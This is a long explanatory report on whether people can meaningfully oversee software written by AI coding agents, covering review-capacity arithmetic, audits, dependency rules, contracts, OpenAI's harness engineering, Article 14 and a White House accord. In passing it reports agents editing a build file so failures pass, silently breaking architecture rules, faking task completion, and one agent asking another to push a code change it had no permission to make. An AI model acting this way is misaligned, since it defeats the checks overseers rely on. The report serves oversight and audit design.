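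The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause the release, including for internal use, of every system that depends on the contribution until the team shows that it has filled the gap. After repeated fails, the responsible unit can lose its authority to release anything. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Failing must not affect anyone's performance review, because people who fear punishment have more reason to hide what they don't know.

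The pause would give companies a strong incentive to maintain understanding. The procedure is still untested, so Bodkin and colleagues outline a three-month pilot with two auditors, 22 audits and no binding consequences. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting the work of training the auditors and arranging their access. That is about 45 auditor-hours per audit. At the same rate, the 45 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate would take about 2,000 hours, almost four times as long as auditing the whole example system. A small software team would need a version that takes much less time.

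The pilot also can't fully validate the method. If the auditors find few gaps, the staff may understand their work well, or the questions may be too easy. The pilot could still show whether two auditors give the same grades. The target is at least 90% agreement.

### Faults that no single change contains

RADAR's scores, AI reviews and random samples all assess one change at a time, so they can miss faults that arise only when two changes combine. In the example, one agent changed the payment service to accept pence instead of pounds, while another added refunds in pounds. Both changes involve money, so a good triage rule would send both to human reviewers. Each change was correct for the version of the code it started from, so its reviewer could reasonably approve it.

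A risk model may also learn little about such faults from past incidents. Adams and colleagues note that engineers can blame the wrong change when several merge close together, which is also when changes are likely to conflict.

Random sampling is no better at finding one bad combination. If exactly one of the example's 435 possible pairs of services is faulty, a random sample of 45 pairs has only about a 10% chance (45/435) of including it, even though 45 checks give a 90% chance of detecting a 5% failure rate. To have a 90% chance of including the faulty pair, the team would have to check 392 pairs, which takes 784 hours at two hours each. Sampling 45 pairs from only the 75 known dependencies would raise the chance to 60%, provided that the faulty pair was one of the 75.

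Sampling changes instead of pairs of services gives even worse odds. If two of a week's 300 changes conflict, a random sample of 45 includes both about 2% of the time. Even then, reviewers are unlikely to notice the conflict if different people read the two changes on different days.

Comprehension audits have a better chance because auditors ask people about a contribution's dependencies and assumptions. An auditor might ask the person responsible for refunds what unit the payment service expects. But that works only if the sample includes the contribution and the auditor thinks to ask.

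A team can improve its chances by having one person read related changes together. In the example, each service averages two changes a day and 2.5 direct callers. One day's changes to a service and its callers therefore total about seven, which take four hours and 40 minutes to read. The reader would then see both the change to pence and the refund in pounds. If the six reviewers read nothing else, they could do this each day for five of the 30 services.

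## Restructuring the system so that fewer things need checking

Triage and sampling help people choose what to read, but they leave the system as complicated as it was. A team can also have its agents build a system that needs less checking.

### Five groups of six services

Suppose the team divides the example's 30 services into five groups of six. Services in the same group can call each other directly, but services outside the group can reach them only through a group interface, a single list of the requests the group accepts. Each group contains 15 pairs of services, which makes 75 pairs inside the groups, and the five groups form another 10 pairs. An auditor then has 85 pairs to consider instead of 435. At two hours per pair, the audit takes 170 hours instead of 870.

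| Services | Groups of six | Pairs without groups | Pairs with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 435 | 75 + 10 = 85 |
| 60 | 10 | 1,770 | 150 + 45 = 195 |
| 300 | 50 | 44,850 | 750 + 1,225 = 1,975 |

The size of the groups matters little. Six groups of five would leave 75 pairs, so the team can group related services, such as payments and fraud checks. If the groups stay this small in a much larger system, most of the pairs will be between groups, so the groups should grow with the system. With g equal groups, n services leave about n²/(2g) + g²/2 pairs. This total is lowest when g³ = n²/2. If the team adjusts the number of groups to follow this formula, doubling the services multiplies the pairs by about 2.5 instead of four.

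Grouping saves less time in the 550-hour audit, because reviewers still have to read all the code and check up to 75 dependencies. The time it saves is in the search for interactions that nobody has listed.

The count of 85 is also correct only if the groups have no hidden links. If services in different groups share a database table, a setting or a permission, one can affect the other without sending a request through either interface. If all 30 services read the same setting, all 360 pairs that cross group boundaries would have to be counted again. The blog ben.page gives smaller examples from inside large programs, where distant code may rely on the name of a stored item or on the order of steps.

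Agents can create hidden links between services while trying to obey a rule against direct ones. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six AI models build a small task-management program whose services could communicate only by publishing events. The comment service had to notify the person assigned to a task, but only the task service knew who that was. In the best solutions, the component that receives users' requests passed that information along. Other agents intercepted events or republished them indirectly, and some silently broke the rule. A check for direct calls would have caught only the agents that broke the rule.

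### Dependency rules

A team can write down its grouping as a list of allowed dependencies and have a program reject any change that adds a dependency not on the list. The program finds the dependencies by reading the import statements in each file, then compares them with the list. For services that run separately, the program must also find the network addresses they call.

Reviewers then no longer have to look for forbidden links in 60 changes a day. They still have to decide which links to allow and whether the code follows rules that depend on its purpose. *ContextCov* (2026), a tool that turns written instructions for agents into automatic checks, can use a dependency map to prove that code has crossed a boundary. To check a rule about which part of the system should handle a task, it uses an AI model and issues only a warning.

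Writing a rule down without enforcing it achieves much less. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) examined 184 dependency rules that open-source developers had written in instruction files for coding agents. The code already broke 33 of the rules (18%) on the day the developers wrote them, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. One file banned a library that the code used in 107 places. Ghimire and Damian think many of these rules describe the design a team wants, not the one it has. An agent that reads both the rule and the code gets contradictory guidance.

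Ghimire and Damian confirmed only 14 new violations among 7,480 later commits to code that the rules covered. The rate was 0.29% for commits with signs of an agent and 0.16% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. At the higher rate, the example's agents would break a rule about once every six working days, and a person would have to read about 345 changes to find one violation. A program can check every change with almost no effort.

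The program will still miss some violations. Ghimire and Damian found violations of five of 40 rules that their program had passed. A team should therefore test its checker by adding a few forbidden links. The team should also keep its list of rules short, because restrictions can make agents' work worse. Canedo cites a study by Dente and colleagues in which added architectural constraints lowered performance by an average of 30 percentage points.

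### Contracts and permissions

If each interface has a contract, reviewers can check a service without reading the services it connects to, as in assume-guarantee reasoning. A change that satisfies every contract doesn't need the five-hour check of neighbouring services. People still have to check that the contracts cover what matters. For example, the tax change would have satisfied a pricing contract that required only "a number with two decimal places".

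The contract's format matters less as models improve. Canedo gave the models the same design in five formats, from ordinary prose to typed definitions of every request. The format barely affected the two strongest models' scores. The weakest model built 33% of the required requests from prose but all of them from the typed definitions.

A contract can also cover an agent's task. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) compared 64 agent runs, some with a contract and some without. All 64 produced correct work and stayed within scope, but reviewers who didn't know which runs had contracts rated the evidence from those runs higher, at 4.73 against 3.90 for the rest. The tasks were too easy to show whether contracts prevent faults, though better evidence should reduce the time reviewers spend searching for it.

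Narrow permissions help enforce the contracts while the system is running. Thirty services have 870 possible one-way links, but the example needs only 75. If the network and databases block the other 795, an undeclared link fails the first time a service tries to use it, even if the dependency checker missed it. Auditors can then ignore the blocked links, but they must still check whether each permitted service could misuse its access. For example, invoicing needs to read prices but not change them.

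Coding agents also need limits, particularly on changing the checks used on their work. O'Reilly retells a story from LinkedIn about an agent that edited a build file so that failed steps were ignored and the build passed with the problem still there. The story is second-hand, but requiring a person's approval for any change to tests, rules or build settings is an easy way to guard against this.

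### Tests generated from contracts

Agents can turn contracts into tests, so people don't have to write the tests themselves. The best evidence is Google's *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent on 90 bugs that the company's engineers had already fixed. For each bug, the agent received the corrected code without its tests or any mention of the bug. It wrote down what each function requires and guarantees, then wrote tests from that description. A test counted as detecting the bug if it passed on the corrected code and failed on the original.

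The agent made five attempts at each bug, 450 in all. It documented the contract that the bug violated in 275 of them (61.1%). It then produced a test that detected the bug in 54.9% of those 275 attempts, compared with 19.4% of the attempts in which it missed the contract.

That gap overstates the benefit of writing contracts, because bugs whose contracts are easy to describe may also be easy to test for. A fairer comparison is with the same agent writing tests directly. In a single attempt, the contract method detected 41.1% of the bugs and the direct method 36.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Over five attempts, the figures were 63.2% and 53.4%, a significant improvement that took 38% more computing. The gain is useful and the extra computing modest, but the contract method still missed more than a third of the bugs.

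People still have to check the contracts, because the agent inferred them from code that was already correct. If it inferred contracts from the pricing service's code after the tax change, it might record that prices include tax and write tests that protect the mistake. Tufano and colleagues' method lets a developer correct the contracts before the agent writes any tests, but they left this step out of their experiment. Every bug in the experiment had a fix in a single file, so the results provide little evidence about faults between services.

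Even when the agent documented the right contract, it sometimes wrote a test that missed the bug, most often because it used inputs too simple to trigger the fault or ignored part of its own description.

### Formal proof for critical parts

A formal proof shows that a property holds in every case its assumptions allow, while tests try only some cases. If a team proved that the shop never refunds more than a customer paid, nobody would have to look for a combination of orders and refunds that breaks this rule. People would still have to decide whether the rule is right and whether the assumptions match the real system.

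In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, people reviewed a specification and never read the generated code line by line. A proof established a conservation rule for the accounts, and the program checked the rule at each stage of its simulated runs. The rule and its proof still applied when the system grew from one-time to scheduled operations, although the code became much longer. But once a specification passed a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped parts of it. A proof about the specification can't reveal that the code omits a feature, so someone has to compare the code with the specification.

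### Staged release and rollback

A staged release limits the harm from faults that every earlier check missed. The team gives the new version to perhaps 1% of customers, watches the results, and then either releases it to more customers or returns everyone to the old version (a rollback).

This is random sampling again, but of orders, which a program can check without using any of the reviewers' reading time. If a fault spoils one order in a thousand, the first 2,302 orders have a 90% chance of including at least one spoiled order. People still have to define what a spoiled order looks like and refund customers who paid too much, because a rollback can't undo a charge. If each release contains a day's 60 changes, someone also has to find the one that caused the fault.

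Every release and rollback also restarts programs, which is safe only if they can stop without losing anything. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examines this in 433 open-source AI agent systems built with the LangGraph framework. These systems run in containers, packages that a hosting platform can stop and replace at any time. LangGraph's documentation explains how agents save conversations and resume work, and the platforms' documentation explains how containers stop, but neither explains what a team must do to make the two work together. The paper lists 14 such obligations, which it calls operational contracts.

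Of the 265 systems that needed to keep data between requests, 37.4% lost it on a restart and 41.5% lost it when the platform replaced the container. LangGraph's production server gives running work 180 seconds to finish, but the container platform Docker normally kills a program ten seconds after sending it a stop signal. All eight deployments the researchers could assess had kept the ten-second limit.

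Mastouri and colleagues based these verdicts on the systems' files, then ran 12 of the systems and triggered restarts and other routine events. Fourteen of the 16 failures they had predicted occurred. A program could therefore do much of this checking before release, using the files alone to test nine of the 14 contracts. Repairs need more care, because only two thirds of the 122 that the researchers found fully solved the problem. The failure rates apply to agent systems and may be lower for ordinary services like the shop's, but any team can restart each of its services during a test and see what disappears.

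### A cap on open tasks

A cap limits how many tasks the agents can have open, including changes waiting for review. When reviewers fall behind, the agents reach the cap and can't start new work, so the queue stops growing. This spares people from resolving conflicts in stale changes and reviewing them again. It doesn't make any review faster. If people read every change, the six reviewers can finish at most 36 a day, so the agents' output would fall from 60 changes a day to 36.

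Richardson (2026), in *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns*, argues that teams too often treat the agents' speed as given when they could choose it. Richardson recommends setting the speed separately for each part of a system, slow for central business logic and tightly connected code, and faster for code that is loosely connected and easy to test. This is a consultant's advice, not a measured result, but it fits the arithmetic of conflicts.

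If the team caps each of the five groups at four open tasks, all 20 agents can keep working, and only 30 of the 190 pairs of tasks are in the same group. At the 1% conflict rate assumed earlier, the expected number of conflicts falls from 1.9 to 0.3 if tasks in different groups never conflict. The real reduction would be smaller, because tasks in the same group are more likely than average to conflict. Tasks in different groups can also conflict when one of them changes a group interface, so the team could limit these changes to one at a time.

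### OpenAI's million lines

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI project that combined several of these measures to build an internal product. The company's coding agent, Codex, wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. The project began in late August 2025 and had about a million lines of code five months later. A team of three engineers, which later grew to seven, merged roughly 1,500 changes, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day.

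The engineers could not have read all the code. Seven people reading 300 lines an hour for four hours a day would need 119 working days, about as long as the whole project had taken.

Instead, the team restricts how the agents arrange the code. Each business area has six layers, from data types to the user interface, and code can depend on other layers in only one direction. Functions that every area needs, such as logins, enter through a single interface. Programs written by Codex enforce these rules, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the violation. The team first tried giving the agents one large instruction file, but it went out of date and took up space the agents needed for the task. The replacement is about 100 lines long and mostly points to other documents.

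People do less and less code review. In February 2026, Lopopolo wrote that engineers could review changes but didn't have to. By the time Latent Space published its interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that spring, most human review happened after merging. People still created each release and approved a basic test of the app before distributing it. According to ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a summary of a later talk, they also reviewed complex plans and interface definitions before merging.

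The approach takes up the engineers' time. At first, they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. Background agents now propose most of the corrections, and a person can usually review one in under a minute. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the seven engineers met for 45 minutes every day to keep up with the system, and that he had often lost track of the state of the code.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The product's code is private, so nobody outside OpenAI can count its lines or faults. The team has published the design of Symphony, its system for coordinating agents, but that doesn't show how well the product works. The interviews all rely on Lopopolo, so they aren't independent confirmation.

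The published figures for OpenAI's output conflict. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports that output rose from 3.5 to 70 changes per engineer per week, while OpenAI's account gives the starting rate as 3.5 per day. The daily figure fits the total of 1,500 changes in five months, whereas at 3.5 a week even seven engineers would have merged only about 530. If the later figure of 70 a week is right, output rose fourfold rather than twentyfold.

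In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. Böckeler also finds that the measures OpenAI describes keep the code tidy, and that the account leaves out how the team verifies that the product does what it should. Lopopolo does describe agents operating the app and recording videos of a fault before and after the repair, but gives no count of the faults that reached users. The project therefore shows that a small team can keep developing a million lines of code without reading every change, but not how reliable the resulting software is.

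A company like the example's retailer would have more trouble copying the approach. OpenAI's team started with an empty repository and built a desktop app without strict reliability requirements, whereas the retailer already has software that handles payments. Böckeler doubts that adding such rules to an old system is always worthwhile, and compares it to running a code checker for the first time and getting an overwhelming number of alerts. Lopopolo doesn't yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

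### Whether the rules grow more slowly than the code

One objection is that people must now review the rules and contracts instead, and a mistake in one can affect hundreds of changes. One participant interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that a weak specification now leads directly to weak code, because AI models don't flag its problems as an experienced engineer would.

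Reviewing rules and contracts instead of code is worthwhile only if they stay much shorter than the code. Dependency rules between groups should stay short because five groups have 20 possible one-way links, and the team has to decide on each only once, however much code the groups contain. Contracts at group interfaces grow when a group offers something new, but not when agents rewrite the code behind them. The banking study's conservation rule stayed the same while the code grew.

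Other kinds of contract don't offer this saving. Tufano and colleagues' agent described every function, including private ones, so its contracts would grow about as fast as the code. Ghimire and Damian cite research that found instruction files also tend to get longer, because developers rarely delete old instructions. A team should therefore have people review the contracts between groups and have agents review the more detailed ones.

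AI can draft the contracts, but the drafts may be wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites an experiment in which 91.7% of ratings put the time saved by AI-drafted specifications in the top two categories. People still had to judge whether the drafts described what they wanted. *AfterVibe* (2026) proposes that people review specifications instead of code, but leaves whether teams can work that way to future research.

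A team can estimate the review burden by counting how many of its past changes would have altered a contract between groups. In the example, four such changes a day, at five hours each, would take 20 of the reviewers' 24 hours. The approach is therefore feasible if no more than about one change in 15 alters a contract and the team is willing to merge the day's other 56 changes based on automatic checks alone.

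## Judging a claim that the software is under human review

A company that merges most changes on automatic checks alone can still tell its board that people oversee the software, because people approve the contracts, read some of the changes and decide when to release a new version. A company whose staff read every line could say the same. An auditor, regulator or board member therefore has to find out what the company means, whether any rule requires it to do more, and what its records show.

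### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" during use (quoted in INNOQ's *Article 14*). According to the law firm DLA Piper, the design must enable overseers to understand the system's capabilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret outputs, override or stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

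As of December 2026, no company yet has to comply with Article 14. Its duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU law already regulates. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives both dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They were set by an amending regulation that delayed the original deadlines and, according to Cooley, another law firm, took effect on 27 July 2026.

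Article 14 would probably never apply to the example order system. It is ordinary software for selling goods, and having AI write a program doesn't make the program a high-risk AI system. If the retailer also used AI to screen job applicants, Article 14 would cover that system. Someone would have to be able to question and overrule its assessments, but the article would not require anyone to read its code.

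Article 14 sets no rate of code review. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Bodkin and colleagues also find that the required level of understanding is poorly specified. They contrast this with nuclear power, where regulators certify each operator's knowledge.

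A board may also see a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold one. Certifiers check whether the company has management processes, but they don't test whether its staff understand the software.

### What the White House Accord requires

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for the most advanced models:

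- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

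It originally had no deadlines either. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company should have | Due |
|---|---|
| Its own team watching over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
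| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In February 2027, a company could truthfully report that it had met every deadline even if its auditor had not reached any conclusion.

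None of these commitments specifies how much code people must review. The controls cover the models' behaviour, particularly whether models gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor might assess that without reading any changes to the company's own code. But the controls are software too, and agents write most of the new code at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so an auditor there has good reason to ask who read the code that monitors the models.

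### What AI companies report about their own reviews

Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing it and only review it. The company says in *When AI builds itself* that if people can't keep up with Claude's output, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". When it launched an automated review tool, Anthropic told customers that code review had already become a bottleneck, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. Both statements are about speed, so they don't show how much code people at Anthropic still read.

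Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, gives more detail in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Several AI reviewers, each with a narrow task, examine every proposed change. Anthropic reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", and some entire codebases require strict human approval. When AI approves a change, the company records the reasons, and people later read a sample weighted towards riskier changes. At first, new AI reviewers only post comments for a person to approve. The security team also tries to slip malicious changes past them as a test.

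This design is sensible and has much in common with Meta's. But Clinton doesn't give the share of code that needs human approval, the size of the sample, or how often people disagree with the sampled approvals. The share of changes that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%, but Clinton attributes the rise to better findings from the AI reviewers.

O'Reilly's account sounds stricter, saying that Anthropic for now expects its engineers to understand every line an agent creates. Both accounts can be true if the engineer directing the agent must understand the code but no second person has to read it. An auditor would need to ask which the company means by "review". Understanding is also hard to maintain. One employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

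Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", according to Bodkin and colleagues. A colleague known online as roon thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These two remarks may not describe the whole company. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much work their agents do and how often people intervene, but none measures whether staff understand the result.

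### Why adding a person may not be enough

*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh at the research institute Data & Society, argues that companies treat oversight as placing a person somewhere in the process. It sets out four conditions for oversight to work: the person must know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Companies often provide a way to intervene, such as a pause button or an approval prompt, without meeting the other conditions. Someone who can't tell what an agent has done won't know when to pause it.

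Passi and Singh warn that such people become "moral crumple zones". Like the part of a car that absorbs a collision, they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. To remedy this, the companies that build agents and those that use them should share responsibility. Builders should make an agent's work easier to inspect. Companies that use agents should give overseers time, training and authority, and guarantee access to the records after an incident.

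Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, do ordinary research tasks. The scientists define a task, such as running an analysis or updating a results file, and run the agents under fixed conditions. They examine the outputs and logs afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously. In some cases, an agent appeared to have completed the task, and only closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

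Fieldwork of this kind can't show how common such failures are. Still, the laboratory scientists were well placed to find them, because they had designed the tasks and could run them again, whereas the example's reviewers have 40 minutes for a change they have never seen. Passi and Singh also expect reliable agents to be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. This fits the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants rarely caught a silent defect if the previous task had been correct.

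Even a well-prepared overseer can have too much to check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with many agents. The utilization of 167% in the example shows this saturation.

The framework's main point is that the available remedies depend on who controls the agents. The retailer runs all 20 of its coding agents, so it can slow them down whenever reviewers fall behind. If a delivery company's agents also changed the software that the shop relies on, the retailer would need that company's agreement to slow them down. An auditor should therefore ask how many agents can change the system and who controls them.

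### The case for keeping a human approval

Some companies have concluded that people should stop reviewing code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* examines StrongDM, a security software company whose AI team bars people from writing or reviewing its code. Agents test the code against replicas of services such as Slack and Jira, and other AI systems estimate how often the software would do what a user needs.

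The article objects more on grounds of responsibility than quality, since it accepts that agents' code may turn out better than people's. If a subtle error lets an intruder into a customer's systems, it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller should answer for it. Customers who ask how StrongDM built the product can get a truthful answer, but no industry standard would help them decide whether a test score is good enough. The standard contracts don't help either, because they disclaim liability in the same words companies used when people reviewed the code.

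Requiring a named person to approve each release would give customers and courts someone to question. It may also make that person more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

Human approval can also stop something that nobody anticipated. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigated incidents and had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent over Slack to push a fix. The request reached a human review step, where a person caught it. Anthropic concluded that it should limit what agents can access and do, including through other agents, instead of relying on the instructions they are given.

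The benefit of human review depends on the approver's skill, which may fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent to oversee a task by doing it, and that AI takes away this practice. In support, Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which using AI to learn a programming library left developers worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. *The oversight paradox* recommends that the rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, and that staff regularly practise without it.

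A person's approval is therefore worth keeping, but a signature alone is poor evidence of oversight. Passi and Singh's conditions give an auditor a better test, because the auditor can check a company's records to see whether its approvers had the time, information and authority to refuse. Chen and Stratton found that comments per change rose after firms adopted agents, which suggests that approval need not become a formality.

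### The figures to ask for

An auditor can test the claim with seven figures, taken from the original records where possible. The table covers 20 working days of the example system, with 1,200 merged changes. The first three results are calculated from the numbers used so far, assuming people read the riskiest 29 of each day's 60 changes. The other four are illustrative assumptions.

| Figure | How to count it | Example |
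|---|---|---|
| Share of changes read | Changes that a person read before merging ÷ all merged changes | 580 of 1,200 (48%) |
| Reading time per line | Time spent reading ÷ changed lines read | 12 seconds |
| Utilization | Hours needed to read every change ÷ hours available | 800 ÷ 480 (167%) |
| Age of approvals | Time and other merges between approval and merging | 1 working day, about 60 merges |
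| Dependencies examined | Those checked since either service last changed what it sends or accepts | 18 of 75 |
| Interaction tests run | Tests on the real services, and the combinations they cover | 22 per release, covering every pair |
| Services someone can explain | Services that a named person explains without AI help | 24 of 30 |

A company can overstate the share of its changes that reviewers read by counting approvals from people who didn't read the change, or by counting the person who started the agent as the reviewer. The auditor should therefore ask for records of which files each reviewer opened.

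Dividing review time by lines of code can also expose an impossible claim. If the six reviewers had read all 1,200 changes, they would have had 480 hours for 240,000 lines, or 7.2 seconds a line instead of 12. If a company's claim implies less than 3.6 seconds a line, its reviewers are exceeding Smart Bear's limit of 1,000 lines an hour and probably aren't reading the code.

A company can make its reviewers' utilization look acceptable by counting only the changes it sends to them. In the example, those changes take 387 of the 480 available hours, or 81%, which shows that the reviewers can keep up with what they receive. The auditor should also ask for the figure that counts every change. In the example it is 167%, which shows that the reviewers could not read everything.

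An average can hide the worst cases among approvals, so the auditor should also ask for the oldest tenth. The auditor should also check whether the reviewer approved the version that was merged.

Examining the 57 dependencies without a current check would take 114 hours, almost five days of the whole team's reading time. Eighteen checks would be more reassuring if they covered payments, permissions and the store of settings than if they covered minor services.

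The number of interaction tests means little by itself, because thousands of tests that use stand-ins for other services may not cover a single pair of real ones. The auditor should also ask which results count as failures and whether any test changes the order of events.

To find out whether someone can explain each service, the auditor should choose the services and ask about them in person, as in a comprehension audit. The auditor can also ask when that person last refused a change and what happened next. If nobody has refused a change in a year, the reviewers may lack the authority to do so, or the changes may have been unusually good. Reading a few approved changes would help the auditor tell which.

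All seven figures measure how much the company checks. To learn how well its reviewers check, the auditor needs to know what share of planted defects they catch. If they catch 22 out of 22, the auditor can be about 90% confident that they miss fewer than a tenth of such defects.

### The finding for the example system

Suppose the retailer has told its board that "all changes to the order system are under human review", and has never planted defects to test its reviewers. On the figures in the table, an honest auditor could sign this:

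The records do not support the company's statement. They support a narrower one, that people read about half of all changes, chosen by estimated risk, before they merge, and that the rest merge after automatic checks alone. Over 20 working days, people read 580 of the 1,200 changes that merged. Reading every change at the same pace would have taken 800 hours, and the reviewers had 480. Approved changes typically merged one working day later, after about 60 other changes. Reviewers had current checks for 18 of the system's 75 dependencies. The company's tests of every pair of services in normal, slow and failed conditions passed, but they did not cover different orders of events. Named employees could explain 24 of the 30 services, and the auditor found nobody who could explain the other six. The company does not know what share of defects its reviewers miss, so the auditor gives no opinion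 on whether human review keeps serious faults out of the system.

Neither Article 14 nor the Accord applies to the retailer's order system, so the finding doesn't mean that the retailer broke either one. But a false claim of human review could cause legal trouble if the retailer repeated it to customers. According to the Stanford article, the US Federal Trade Commission's enforcement has focused on deceptive marketing and consumer protection.

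The retailer could adopt the narrower statement immediately. To make the original statement true, it would need either to have at least 13 reviewers or to keep its present six and run no more than nine agents. The auditor would still have to report the 57 dependencies without a current check and the six services that nobody could explain.
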